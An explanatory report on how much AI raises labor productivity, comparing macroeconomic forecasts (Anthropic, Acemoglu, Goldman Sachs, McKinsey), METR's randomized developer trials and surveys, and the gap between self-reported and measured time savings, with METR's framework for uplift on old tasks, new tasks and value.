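*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) addresses the objection that the models often fail. Claude judged whether each task had succeeded in a million Claude.ai conversations and a million records from the API, through which companies' own software calls Claude. The researchers then multiplied the logarithm of each task's speedup by its success rate. On Claude.ai, about two-thirds of college-level tasks succeeded. Among API tasks, the success rate fell from around 60% for work that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% for work that would take five hours or more.

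Appel and colleagues also addressed the objection that some tasks can't replace others. The logarithm in the November formula is right if workers keep spending as many hours on the faster tasks as before and produce five times as much. The insurance office described earlier had no use for five times as many letters. With the same 11% of work and the same 80% saving, its formula is 1 / (1 − 0.11 × 0.8) − 1, or 9.6% over ten years, half as much as the November formula gives. They accounted for this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one kind of work can replace another. An elasticity of 1 reproduces the November method, and at 0.5 the slower tasks limit the gain from the faster ones.

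| Percentage points added to annual labor productivity growth | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| November method | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Allowing for failed tasks | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Allowing for failed tasks and bottlenecks (elasticity 0.5) | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Appel and colleagues say the first correction roughly halves the gain, which fits the API figure better than the Claude.ai figure, which falls by a third. If the elasticity is 1.5, so that workers can concentrate on whatever AI does fastest, and the calculation ignores failures, the projection rises to between 2.2 and 2.6 points.

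The correction for failure may be too small. Scaling the speedup by the success rate makes sense if people can tell in advance which parts of a job to hand over, so that they lose no time to failures. At the other extreme, a user spends 17 minutes on each attempt with Claude and, in the one case in three that fails, does the whole 84-minute task by hand. The task then takes 45 minutes on average, and the projected gain is about 0.7 points a year instead of 1.2. Most real failures probably fall between these extremes.

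The projection depends more on how often a task must appear in the data to be counted than on either correction. From a million conversations, Appel and colleagues counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times. They explain in a note that they chose this cutoff because it reproduced the earlier projection of 1.8 percentage points a year. Counting tasks that appeared at least 15 times would have raised the projection to about 5 points a year. At a fivefold speedup, that is like raising the share of affected work from 11% to 31% of wages.

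Neither cutoff is obviously correct. Fifteen conversations in a million show that somebody has tried Claude on a task, but they are weak evidence that everyone who does the task would save 80%. A cutoff of 200, however, counts many real uses as saving nothing. It's hard to put much weight on the first decimal place of 1.8 when a defensible change to one setting nearly triples the estimate.

### Acemoglu, Goldman Sachs and McKinsey

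Earlier forecasters had no AI conversations to analyze, so they began with *exposure*, which *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) defines as the working time that current AI could save. In the best-known method, human annotators and GPT-4 mark the tasks in an occupation that AI could help someone finish in half the time at the same quality. Exposure measures what is technically feasible, and researchers who compare it with actual use find large gaps in several occupations. It tends to be too high as a forecast for the next few years.

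*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025), first circulated in 2024, projects a much smaller gain. It takes 19.9% of tasks as exposed to AI and assumes that only 23% of those will be cheap enough to automate within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. *Goldman sees significant economic upside from AI adoption* reports the resulting gains as 0.7% in total factor productivity and 1.1% in GDP. These figures imply an average cost saving of about 15% on the affected tasks, or about 27% of their labor costs, since labor receives 57% of income in the exposed industries. The 0.5% mentioned at the start of the report is lower because Acemoglu expects AI to save less on tasks that are harder to learn.

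The weakest of Acemoglu's inputs is his estimate that 23% of the tasks AI could do would be profitable to automate. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, traces the figure to Svanberg and colleagues (2024), who studied computer vision, where a firm may have to build a costly system for a single task. One chatbot subscription can be used for many tasks, so the figure is probably too low for language models, and more so as prices fall.

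Economists at Goldman Sachs published a much larger forecast in March 2023. Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues predicted that generative AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth for ten years. They estimated that it could automate a quarter of all US work tasks. They classed 13 of the 39 kinds of work activity in O*NET as exposed to AI, and assumed that AI could handle them up to the middle of a seven-point scale of difficulty. About 7% of workers would lose their jobs and mostly find slightly less productive ones. Another 63% would keep their jobs and become more productive, in line with studies of firms that had already adopted AI, whose productivity typically grew 2 to 3 percentage points a year faster.

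Those studies contributed more to the forecast than the job losses did, since it would still have been 1.2 points with no displacement. They all date from 2022 or earlier, before ChatGPT came into general use, and firms that adopt a technology early may have been improving faster anyway, so this input could easily be too high. The assumed limit on how difficult a task AI could do mattered even more. The boost would be 0.3 points if AI could do no more than skim a short article for its main point, and 2.9 points if it could analyze the cost of medical care across all US hospitals.

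Goldman's economists forecast a cumulative gain of 15% in labor productivity and GDP, while Acemoglu forecasts 1.1% in GDP. Goldman's economists attribute over 80% of the difference to two assumptions, the share of tasks AI affects and what happens to displaced workers. Replacing Acemoglu's 4.6% of tasks with 25%, and changing nothing else, raises his result to about 6%. Most of the remaining nine percentage points come from people moving into new jobs and from AI creating new kinds of work. Acemoglu leaves both out, and *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that such omissions remove the most important channels from a paper that claims to cover the whole economy.

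| Forecast | Share of work affected | Saving on that work | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% of tasks | about 27% of labor cost | GDP +1.1% |
| Hatzius and colleagues | 25% of tasks | no single figure | labor productivity +15% |
| Tamkin and McCrory | about 11% of wages | 80% of time | labor productivity +19% |

Tamkin and McCrory get a slightly larger total than Goldman from less than half the share of work, because their saving per task is much larger. Their share of work is 2.4 times Acemoglu's, and their saving per task, measured in logarithms, is five times his, so they differ from him mainly on how much time AI saves. Acemoglu and Goldman disagree mainly about how much work AI will reach, so better evidence on time savings would do little to settle their dispute.

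The consulting firm McKinsey instead added up the value of 63 specific uses of generative AI and reached $2.6 to $4.4 trillion a year, in a June 2023 report that Thompson (2023) quotes. Hatzius and colleagues equate 7% of world GDP with almost $7 trillion, so McKinsey's total is about 2.6% to 4.4% of world output. This would be a one-time, lasting increase in the level of output, not an increase in its yearly growth rate. Acemoglu's column attributes to McKinsey a much larger forecast of 3 to 4 extra percentage points of GDP growth every year until 2040, which would compound to a gain of at least 65%. The 63 uses can't account for a gain that large, so the two figures must describe different things.

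### The latest figures

Goldman Sachs' headline estimate has hardly changed since 2023. In the bank's *How will AI impact the labor market* (June 2026), Joseph Briggs, who worked on the original report, still gave a baseline productivity gain of 15%. That figure applies at "full adoption," so the gain to expect in measured productivity depends heavily on when full adoption happens. The 2023 report expected a ten-year boom to begin only once about half of businesses were using generative AI. Spreading the same gain over twenty years instead of ten would halve the yearly boost, and spreading it over thirty would cut it to a third.

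Goldman's estimates of the gain are smaller when its economists specify when it will arrive. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported a forecast from Briggs of a 9% rise in US productivity, with the same 25% of tasks eventually automated. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* estimates that AI will add 0.4 percentage points to annual US growth by 2034. In March 2026, according to Fortune, the bank's analysts still saw no meaningful relationship between AI adoption and productivity across the economy, although companies reported a median gain of around 30% in two specific uses. People who quote the 15% as a forecast for the coming decade are assuming faster adoption than Goldman does.

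Acemoglu spoke in the same June 2026 program, mostly about jobs. He expects net job losses of less than 2% to 4% over five years, and thinks AI will spread slowly outside programming because large employers still lack reliable applications they can simply install. Anthropic's most recent figures are from its January revision.

Professional forecasters, who predict growth from all causes together, have raised their forecasts only a little. Their median forecast for US productivity growth over the next ten years rose from 1.3% a year in 2023 to 1.8% in early 2026, according to Kishor, in *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?*. Anthropic's first number is also 1.8%, but it is the growth AI would add, while the forecasters' figure is total growth. Even if the forecasters raised their median entirely because of AI, they would be attributing half a percentage point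 a year to it.

### What if the models keep improving?

All of these calculations are based on a particular generation of AI, but models keep improving. Tamkin and McCrory assumed that in ten years people would be using models no better than those of late 2025. They considered this unlikely, and suggested that 1.8% might be close to a lower bound for that reason. Appel and colleagues' data end just before the release of Claude Opus 4.5. They cite tests by the research group METR in which Anthropic's previous model, Sonnet 4.5, succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person two hours. Opus 4.5 had the same success rate on tasks that take about five hours.

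Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, tried to measure how much that kind of progress is worth. Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did realistic tasks from their professions, taking about 26 minutes each, for pay that doubled if expert graders scored the work highly. Chance decided whether they worked alone or with one of thirteen models of different ages and sizes. For each year later that a model came out, people finished about 8% faster. Merali projected this progress forward and put the result into Acemoglu's framework:

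0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 0.199, or a gain of about 20% over ten years

The projection multiplies Acemoglu's share of exposed tasks by the projected gain on each task and by labor's share of income. The last two multiply to almost exactly 1, so the result is almost equal to the exposed share.

Better models explain only part of the jump from Acemoglu's estimate of about 1% to Merali's 20%. Merali also assumes that running the models will stay cheap and so counts all exposed tasks, while Acemoglu applies a cost filter that leaves 23% of them. Applying that filter to Merali's estimate lowers it to 4.6%, which is still several times Acemoglu's total.

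The experiment also gives some reasons for caution about the projection. Earnings per minute rose by $1.58 on analysis and writing tasks but by only $0.34 on tasks that required several steps with outside tools, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance. Merali notes that participants had only a basic chat window, so the result may understate what current models can do on such work. A bigger problem for the forecast is that newer models produced better work on their own, but people using them did not hand in better work than people using older models. Merali thinks users stop once a draft is good enough. If so, later models will mostly save people time, and much of the improvement in what the models can produce will not show up in the finished work.

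The record of professional forecasters gives some support to the view that cautious projections can miss a boom. Kishor finds that from 1992 to 1998 they held their ten-year forecast of productivity growth at 1.5% a year, but growth over the following decade was between 2.1% and 2.7%. By 2004, just as the internet boom was ending, they had raised the forecast to 2.5%, and growth then fell to 1.3%.

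## Time saved as workers report it and as trials measure it

Most of the projections in the last section depend on how much time AI saves on a task. The easiest way to estimate this is to ask the people who use it, but they tend to overestimate it. The research group METR has run two trials that measured the time instead, and in the first it also asked the participating software developers how much time they thought AI had saved them. The trials show how inaccurate such answers can be and how hard it has become to check them.

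### What goes into a self-report

Suppose a developer fixes a bug with an AI tool in 40 minutes. She knows roughly how long the fix took, but not how long it would have taken without the tool. She can't find out by fixing it again by hand, because she now knows where the bug is. To estimate the time saved, she has to compare the time she remembers with a guess at how long the fix would have taken without it.

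For short tasks, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *The efficiency-gain illusion* that the imagined time was the more reliable part of the estimate. They asked 600 American adults to predict how long simple jobs, such as adding up numbers or writing a thank-you note, would take them alone and with help. Some were asked about help from a chatbot, and others about help from another person. A second sample of 1,001 people then did the jobs after being randomly assigned to work alone or with a chatbot (GPT-4o).

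People predicted that the chatbot would save them about 56 seconds a task. It saved 7.5 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. Their predictions for working alone were close, at 99 seconds against an actual 94, but they expected a task to take 43 seconds with AI, and it took 86. They seem to have forgotten the time needed to write the prompt, which averaged 49 seconds, longer than they had expected the whole task to take. On the easier versions of the tasks, people with the chatbot were 10 seconds slower than people without it. People expected human help to save only about 11 seconds.

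For mental effort, by contrast, people judged correctly how little the chatbot would require but overestimated how much working alone would take. In another experiment, a little experience didn't improve people's judgment. Those who had just done two tasks with AI were less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, and they chose AI for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% among people who had started out alone.

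These were paid online participants doing tasks of under five minutes, which leave little time to save, so the size of the error probably doesn't apply to several hours of programming. Programmers might also judge tools they use every day more accurately.

Even a worker with a perfect memory can give a misleading report, because some of the extra work created by using AI comes later or falls to someone else. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who use the same model to draft a one-page brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against its sources, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and sends it unchecked after six minutes. By the clock, the second analyst saved 28 minutes more than the first, but someone else will have to deal with the two wrong figures.

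Lijo suggests reporting the time saved together with the correction time per error at which the saving disappears. If a tool saves 18 minutes a task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to fix (18 ÷ 0.03). Lijo also cites a trial that gave consultants a task chosen to be just beyond what the AI did well. Those who used the AI were faster than the control group but 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer, so asking them only about time would have shown a gain.

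The wording of a survey question can leave out some of AI's drawbacks. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a study of people who use coding agents, the question about hours covered only time saved or lost through the respondent's own tool. The total therefore excluded time spent dealing with colleagues' AI-generated material. It also excluded mental strain, which 31% of the technical users said agents had increased and 51% said agents had reduced.

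### Sixteen developers in early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, asked people how much time they believed AI saved them and measured the time saved in the same group. They recruited 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and help to improve. On average, the programmers had worked on their project for five years, and the project had more than a million lines of code.

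Each developer listed real tasks the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The developers earned $150 an hour and completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

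Developers in the study by Becker and colleagues forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The measured result therefore fell 43 percentage points short of the forecast, and the realization rate was negative. Even at the favorable end of the interval, the developers' estimate afterward was off by 22 points. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate. Economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%, although Becker and colleagues offered to pay them more for more accurate forecasts.

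The measured times were also self-reported. Developers logged how long they spent on each task, with or without AI, and the researchers could compare some of the entries with screen recordings. But developers can observe how long they spend on a task, and because the tasks that allowed AI were chosen at random, nobody had to guess how long a task would have taken in the other condition.

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they were wrong about whether AI would shorten the tasks.

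Lijo recalculated the 19% slowdown from the public data and also found a slowdown with two other calculations. The 19% figure describes the typical task. Comparing total hours, which gives long tasks more weight, puts the slowdown at 24%. Without any adjustment it is 34%, because random assignment happened to give the AI condition slightly harder tasks, judging by the developers' own forecasts.

The same data support a much weaker claim about individual tasks. Lijo calculates that AI could have helped on anywhere between 3% and 82% of them. The range is so wide because each developer did each task only once, either with AI or without it. If a task took three hours with AI, neither the researchers nor the worker can tell whether it would have taken two hours or four without it, so the researchers can only compare averages.

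### Why the developers were slower, and why they didn't notice

Becker and colleagues labeled 143 hours of screen recordings to see where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for the model (about 4% of their time) and reviewing or cleaning up its output (about 9%). They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the code and writing it by hand.

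The slowdown was larger on tasks that a developer already knew how to do. This fits the developers' reports that AI helped with an unfamiliar tool or dataset but lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up over years on their own projects.

The developers were free to stop using AI, so their continued use suggests that they didn't notice the slowdown. Some said that working with AI took less effort, but Becker and colleagues could not establish whether they were accepting slower work because it was easier. If they were, they may have reported some of the saved effort as saved time.

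This result comes from developers who knew their code exceptionally well, using the AI tools of February to June 2025. Becker and colleagues warn against extending it to other software work and say their evidence is consistent with large speedups on new projects or unfamiliar code. They also expected that more reliable models could speed up even these developers.

### The follow-up, and why it probably underestimates the gain

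METR began a second trial in August 2025. METR (2026) reported on 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the earlier trial, and more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which carry out a whole job in many steps with little supervision.

| Trial | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
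| February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither group on its own shows a clear speedup. The shift from +19% to −18% is better evidence of a change, because the widths of the two intervals suggest that a difference that large would seldom arise by chance. However, the 10 developers who came back may not be typical of the original 16. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but describes its own data as very weak evidence of how much.

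The trial's main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Participants had to give it up for about half of their tasks, and a growing share of developers refused to join, even though they would be paid for work of their own choosing. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. The trial therefore presumably lost the developers who expected the most from AI.

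Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

A hypothetical developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. AI saves her 5 minutes on each of eight tasks and 80 minutes on each of the other two, cutting her total time from 1,000 minutes to 800, or 20%. If she keeps the two tasks with the largest savings out of the trial, the researchers will correctly calculate a saving of only 5% on the remaining eight.

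Lower pay probably made both problems worse. METR had cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50, and some people who would give up their tools for $150 wouldn't do it for $50.

Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. METR judged this a smaller problem. If the abandoned tasks were the ones that would have taken longest without AI, the measured average for work without AI would be too low, which would again make AI look less useful than it was.

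Running several agents at once has a less predictable effect, and it makes minutes per task a poorer measure of the work. Some developers told METR that when they did something unrelated while waiting for an agent, they found it hard to say how long the task had taken. If they logged the whole wait, the task would look slow even though they had also done other work. If they logged only the minutes of close attention, they could easily leave out time spent switching back and forth.

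The argument that the missing people and tasks bias the estimate downward depends on developers being able to tell where AI helps most. Developers in the earlier trial were wrong about whether it helped at all, but a person can misjudge the average effect and still rank tasks roughly correctly. Those developers did say that AI was most useful on unfamiliar work, and it slowed them down less there. METR also thinks that only a minority of developers and tasks are missing, which limits the bias. The true saving for these developers was therefore probably larger than the estimates in the table, but the trial can't determine by how much.

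### What 349 technical workers said in 2026

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three different ways how much more value people were producing, which can differ from speed because AI makes it easy to do quick jobs that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

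The threefold speedup reported in the survey would mean spending 67% less time on a task. Returning developers in the follow-up trial spent 18% less, which corresponds to working 1.22 times as fast, and even the favorable end of their interval, 38%, corresponds to only 1.6 times. Part of the gap must reflect a real difference in speedup, since the survey came later, when the tools were better, and the trial left out some of AI's best uses. But the developers and tasks missing from the trial would have to make an enormous difference to bring 1.22 up to 3.

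METR gives several reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans toward thinking this knowledge made their answers more accurate, though they may have overcorrected or may do work that AI helps with less.

The researchers also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. They could see public results for two of them, and were confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others made claims that didn't fit what the researchers knew of the agents' abilities. One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but the gain looked to be more in quantity than in value. The last two had given too little detail to judge.

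Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and half of all respondents regularly used Claude Code, so the sample probably leans toward enthusiasts. Their recollections are also hard to reconcile with the earlier evidence. They estimated a 1.3-times gain in value for March 2025, the middle of the first trial, whose developers also thought they were working faster when they were working more slowly.

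The researchers also tried a check based on money. The median respondent would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, a sacrifice one might expect if the gains were large. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because the employer gets most of the benefit of faster work.

In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), an AI model, rather than the workers, estimated how long jobs would have taken without AI. The model read 5,305 records of work that seven METR staff had done with Claude Code in January 2026 and estimated the time an experienced engineer would have needed for each job, much as Claude did for Anthropic's projection. Like workers' own estimates, these are guesses. Dividing them by the time people actually spent gave speedups from about 1.5 to 13 times. The researcher treats these speedups as a soft upper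 bound and believes the true gain was substantially lower.

### How other trials compare

METR's numbers are at the low end of the experimental evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts typical gains at 20% to 60% in controlled studies and 15% to 30% in most experiments on real work.

In one of the trials with the largest effects, freelance programmers wrote a simple web server in JavaScript, and those with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, took 56% less time. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compares that trial with the one by Becker and colleagues and attributes the difference in results to the complexity of the tasks. That is plausible, but the trials also differed in other ways. The freelancers were starting from scratch on a standard exercise that had probably appeared many times in the model's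 training data, while the open-source developers in the Becker trial were changing code they knew very well. Two trials that differ in so many ways can't show how much each difference mattered.

A wider set of studies helps. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, summarize several.

| People and work | Average result with AI |
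|---|---|
| 758 consultants, on tasks that suit AI | 25% faster, 12% more tasks completed |
| 5,172 customer-support agents | 15% more issues resolved per hour |
| 4,867 software developers, three field experiments | 26% more tasks completed |
| Kenyan entrepreneurs with an AI business adviser | no significant effect on revenue or profit |

Gains varied widely between people. Among the customer-support agents, novices and lower-skilled workers gained 30% to 34%, and the most experienced gained little. Cruces and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment where 1,174 adults in Argentina answered an email from a fictional boss about a business problem. Without AI, people with more education wrote much better answers than people with less. An assistant based on GPT-4.1 improved everyone's scores and closed about three-quarters of the gap. Participants who had used the assistant did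 no worse than the others on follow-up questions answered without it.

AI does not always help beginners most, although METR's finding that it slowed experts down would fit that pattern. In Kenya, the better-performing entrepreneurs gained and the weaker ones lost, and a study of more than 160,000 software developers found the gains concentrated among the experienced. Experience probably matters less than what the tool supplies and whether the user already has it. A support agent in her first month can use good answers from the AI, but a struggling shopkeeper may get advice that she cannot judge.

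The results in the table also measure different things. Becker and colleagues point out that developers can complete more tasks by splitting the same work into smaller pieces, or write more lines of code to do the same thing, so they had their developers define the tasks before the coin flip.

### Trials of newer tools

There is much less experimental evidence on agents. According to the review in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), the best-known productivity studies all tested an earlier generation of tools, which complete a line of code or answer questions in a chat. METR's follow-up is a partial exception, but it has the problems already described.

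In a recent trial outside programming, *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) tested Figma Make, a tool that turns written requests into working designs. They work for Figma, which sells the tool, but an outside research firm recruited the participants and ran the sessions. The 50 product designers and 50 product managers each tried to make three changes to a social media app: a dark color scheme, a new menu item and a pop-up panel for comments. Participants were randomly assigned to work with or without the tool, and a moderator stopped the timer once the result matched a reference picture.

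Averaged over the three tasks, people with the tool took about 20% less time. Product managers, who don't usually do design work, took 35% less time in total. Designers took 17% less, which was barely statistically significant. In a different version of the analysis, the designers' saving shrank to about three minutes and could have been due to chance.

These figures cover only tasks that people finished, and the tool affected who finished. On the hardest task, the comment panel, it raised the proportion of product managers who succeeded by 38 percentage points. Those extra finishers were presumably slower than the managers who could finish without the tool, so including them would make its time saving look smaller than it was. The time saving also doesn't count the gain from being able to do the task at all.

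Figma Make users still ask for one change after another in a conversation (participants sent about five prompts for the comment panel). The trial therefore provides little evidence about agents that work alone for hours. Most of the available numbers on those agents come from the people who use or sell them.

### Results look better when people rate themselves

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of AI coding assistants. Together the studies used 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, and a typical study used about five. The review collected 167 results from the 27 studies that set out to measure productivity and classified each as positive, negative, neutral or mixed. The table sorts those results in two ways, first by what the researchers measured and then by how they reported it.

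| Kind of result | Number | Positive | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' perceptions | 90 | 71% | 17% | 7% |
| Objective measures | 77 | 55% | 30% | 14% |
| Tendency described in words | 54 | 81% | 6% | 13% |
| Shares of respondents | 37 | 57% | 30% | 0% |
| Statistical test | 76 | 54% | 32% | 13% |

The zero for shares of respondents comes from how the questions are worded. Many questionnaires ask people to agree or disagree with a statement like "AI improves my productivity." People whom AI slows down and people who notice no change can both only answer "disagree." Wittig and colleagues point out that researchers can't tell these answers apart, so a loss may be recorded as no effect.

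The gap between 71% and 55% may partly reflect exaggeration, but it doesn't measure how much people exaggerate, because the perceptions and the objective measures mostly come from different studies with different developers and tasks. The review also counts only the direction of each result, so a gain of 2% counts as much as a gain of 50%. Some of the results counted as "no effect" are probably modest gains that failed statistical tests because the studies had too few participants.

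Surveys may also give higher numbers than experiments partly because their respondents had better tools. According to METR, the most relevant experiments, apart from its own two, mostly took place in 2024 or earlier, and the most relevant surveys in 2025 or later. METR knows of only one study, the trial of the 16 developers, that collected both self-reported and measured time savings from the same people on the same outcome.

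### What self-reports can support

Self-reports are good evidence of things a worker can observe, such as how often she uses a tool, how long a task took if she logged it at the time, and where the tool fails. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, 67 people described how they had lost time. About half named wrong or low-quality output, and 18% named checking it. A firm could use these answers to decide what to fix. Asking people is usually the only practical way to measure effort, strain or satisfaction, so the small time savings of the doctors with AI scribes are no reason to doubt their improved task-load scores.

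Asking the same people the same question every few months can also show whether time savings are growing, if their bias stays about the same. That bias may shift, because people's expectations change along with the tools, and METR's staff seem to have changed their answers after reading METR's research.

Reported time savings depend heavily on who is asked and about what. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), workers who had used generative AI in the previous week reported that it had cut their working time by an average of 3.8%. About half reported almost no change, a small group reported savings of more than 20%, and a few said that their work had taken longer. METR's median, also self-reported, was much higher, at three times as fast. The figures differ partly because the first question covered the whole working week, including work done without AI, while METR asked about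 speed on tasks, and partly because METR's respondents were keen users in technical jobs.

Workers reported savings of 3.8% in one survey and the equivalent of 67% in another, so no standard correction would turn a self-reported saving into a true one. The 16 developers overestimated their gains by about 40 points. Subtracting 40 points from 67% leaves 27%, well within the range of the trials, but subtracting them from 3.8% would mean that the average user of generative AI loses more than a third of the working week by using it, which is implausible.

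## Time saved and value gained when the mix of tasks changes

A worker can overstate what AI does for her even if she knows exactly how long each job would have taken by hand. If she uses AI to make a chart in ten minutes that would have taken a day, she might report a day saved. But she would never have spent a day on that chart, so she hasn't gained a day's worth of work.

### Three kinds of uplift

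In May 2026, METR published a note that separates three measures of uplift, the factor by which AI raises speed or value. METR defines "old tasks" as what a person would do on a typical day before AI was available, and "new tasks" as what she does once she has it, including anything she still does by hand.

- Uplift on old tasks is the time the old tasks take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
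- Uplift on new tasks is the time the new tasks would take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
- Uplift in value is the value of what she produces with AI, after rearranging her time, divided by the value of what she produced before.

METR gives the example of a software engineer who works eight hours a day, half on documents and half on pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). Each document or pull request takes her an hour. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. She still spends four hours on each kind of work, so she now finishes eight pull requests a day instead of four.

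| | Documents | Pull requests | Hours by hand | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| New tasks | 4 | 8 | 12 | 8 |

The uplift on old tasks is 8 ÷ 6, or +33%, and on new tasks it is 12 ÷ 8, or +50%. The uplift in value depends on how much she wants of each kind of work. METR assumes that a day is worth the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, so a day with no documents is worth nothing, however many pull requests she writes. Her day was worth 4 and is now worth about 5.7, an uplift of 41%.

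METR expects the three measures to come in this order:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

The options she turned down put bounds on how much more the new day is worth. With AI, the old day's work takes six hours, so in eight hours she could do a third more of everything. She prefers four documents and eight pull requests, so that day must be worth at least a third more than the old one. Before AI, the new day's work would have taken 12 hours, so she could have done only two-thirds of it in eight. She preferred four of each, so the old day must be worth at least two-thirds of the new one, which makes the new one worth at most 1.5 times the old.

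The proof in *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) assumes that a person has a fixed amount of time, knows how much AI helps with each task, and divides her time to get the most value. It also assumes that AI makes no task slower and that doubling the amount of every task doubles the value. The result comes from the economics of prices, where Konüs used it in the 1920s to put limits on the true change in the cost of living.

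### The question that gives the largest answer

The three measures diverge when AI greatly speeds up one kind of work. Suppose a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI, while a document takes an hour either way. Suppose also that an engineer does best by splitting her eight-hour day evenly between the two tasks, both before and after AI. Before AI, she wrote four documents and four-fifths of a pull request a day. With AI, she writes four of each.

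| Measure | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 8 hours by hand ÷ 4.8 hours with AI | +67% |
| Value | √(4 × 4) ÷ √(4 × 0.8) | +124% |
| New tasks | 24 hours by hand ÷ 8 hours with AI | +200% |

With AI, her day's output is worth 2.24 times what it was before. If a manager asks her that evening how long the day's work would have taken without AI, the correct answer is 24 hours, and the manager will conclude that AI has tripled her productivity. That overstates the gain, because without AI she would have written less code instead of working for 24 hours.

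People can take a survey question about speed to mean either their old tasks or their new ones. METR (2026) guesses that respondents to Anthropic's staff surveys have the new tasks in mind, which would raise their answers. METR gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the working week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the work done in a 40-hour week would have taken 156 hours, 120 for the website and 36 for everything else, so AI appears to have made this person 3.9 times as fast even if the website has little value.

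To estimate value, METR asked its own respondents how long they would have needed to deliver "equally valuable work" without AI, which lets them imagine doing different work. As the inequality predicts, their reported gains in value were smaller than their threefold gain in speed, although METR had expected a wider gap.

Changes in the mix of tasks can also affect trials. AI didn't seem to change which tasks developers did in the early 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues, so the time they saved or lost was probably close to the change in value. METR, which ran that trial and a later one, thinks both may have used a mix between old and new tasks, which makes the results harder to interpret. In the later trial, developers used to working with AI may have listed tasks they would once have skipped, which would raise the measured uplift. But many developers held tasks back from the trial, which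 would lower it.

### Cadillac tasks

METR calls a task that someone does only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task." In *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, Cunningham (2026) compares AI to making a Cadillac cost the same as a Toyota, rather than making every car cheaper. A Toyota driver who then buys a Cadillac is better off, but by less than the difference between the two old prices, because she was not willing to pay the old Cadillac price.

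Cunningham and Whitfill measure the true gain with a demand curve, which plots how many jobs of one kind a person would do against the time each job takes. Suppose an analyst writes two reports a month when each takes ten hours, and ten a month once AI cuts the time to two hours. She would have written a third report if each had taken nine hours, a fourth at eight hours, and so on down to the tenth, which is only just worth two hours to her.

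She saves 16 hours a month if we count only the two reports she did before, and 80 if we count all ten at eight hours each. The true gain is 44 hours. The third report was worth nine hours to her and took two, a gain of seven, and each later report gains her one hour less than the one before it, so the eight new reports add 28 hours to the 16. On a graph, 16 and 80 are the areas of two rectangles, and 44 is the area under the curve between the old time per report and the new one.

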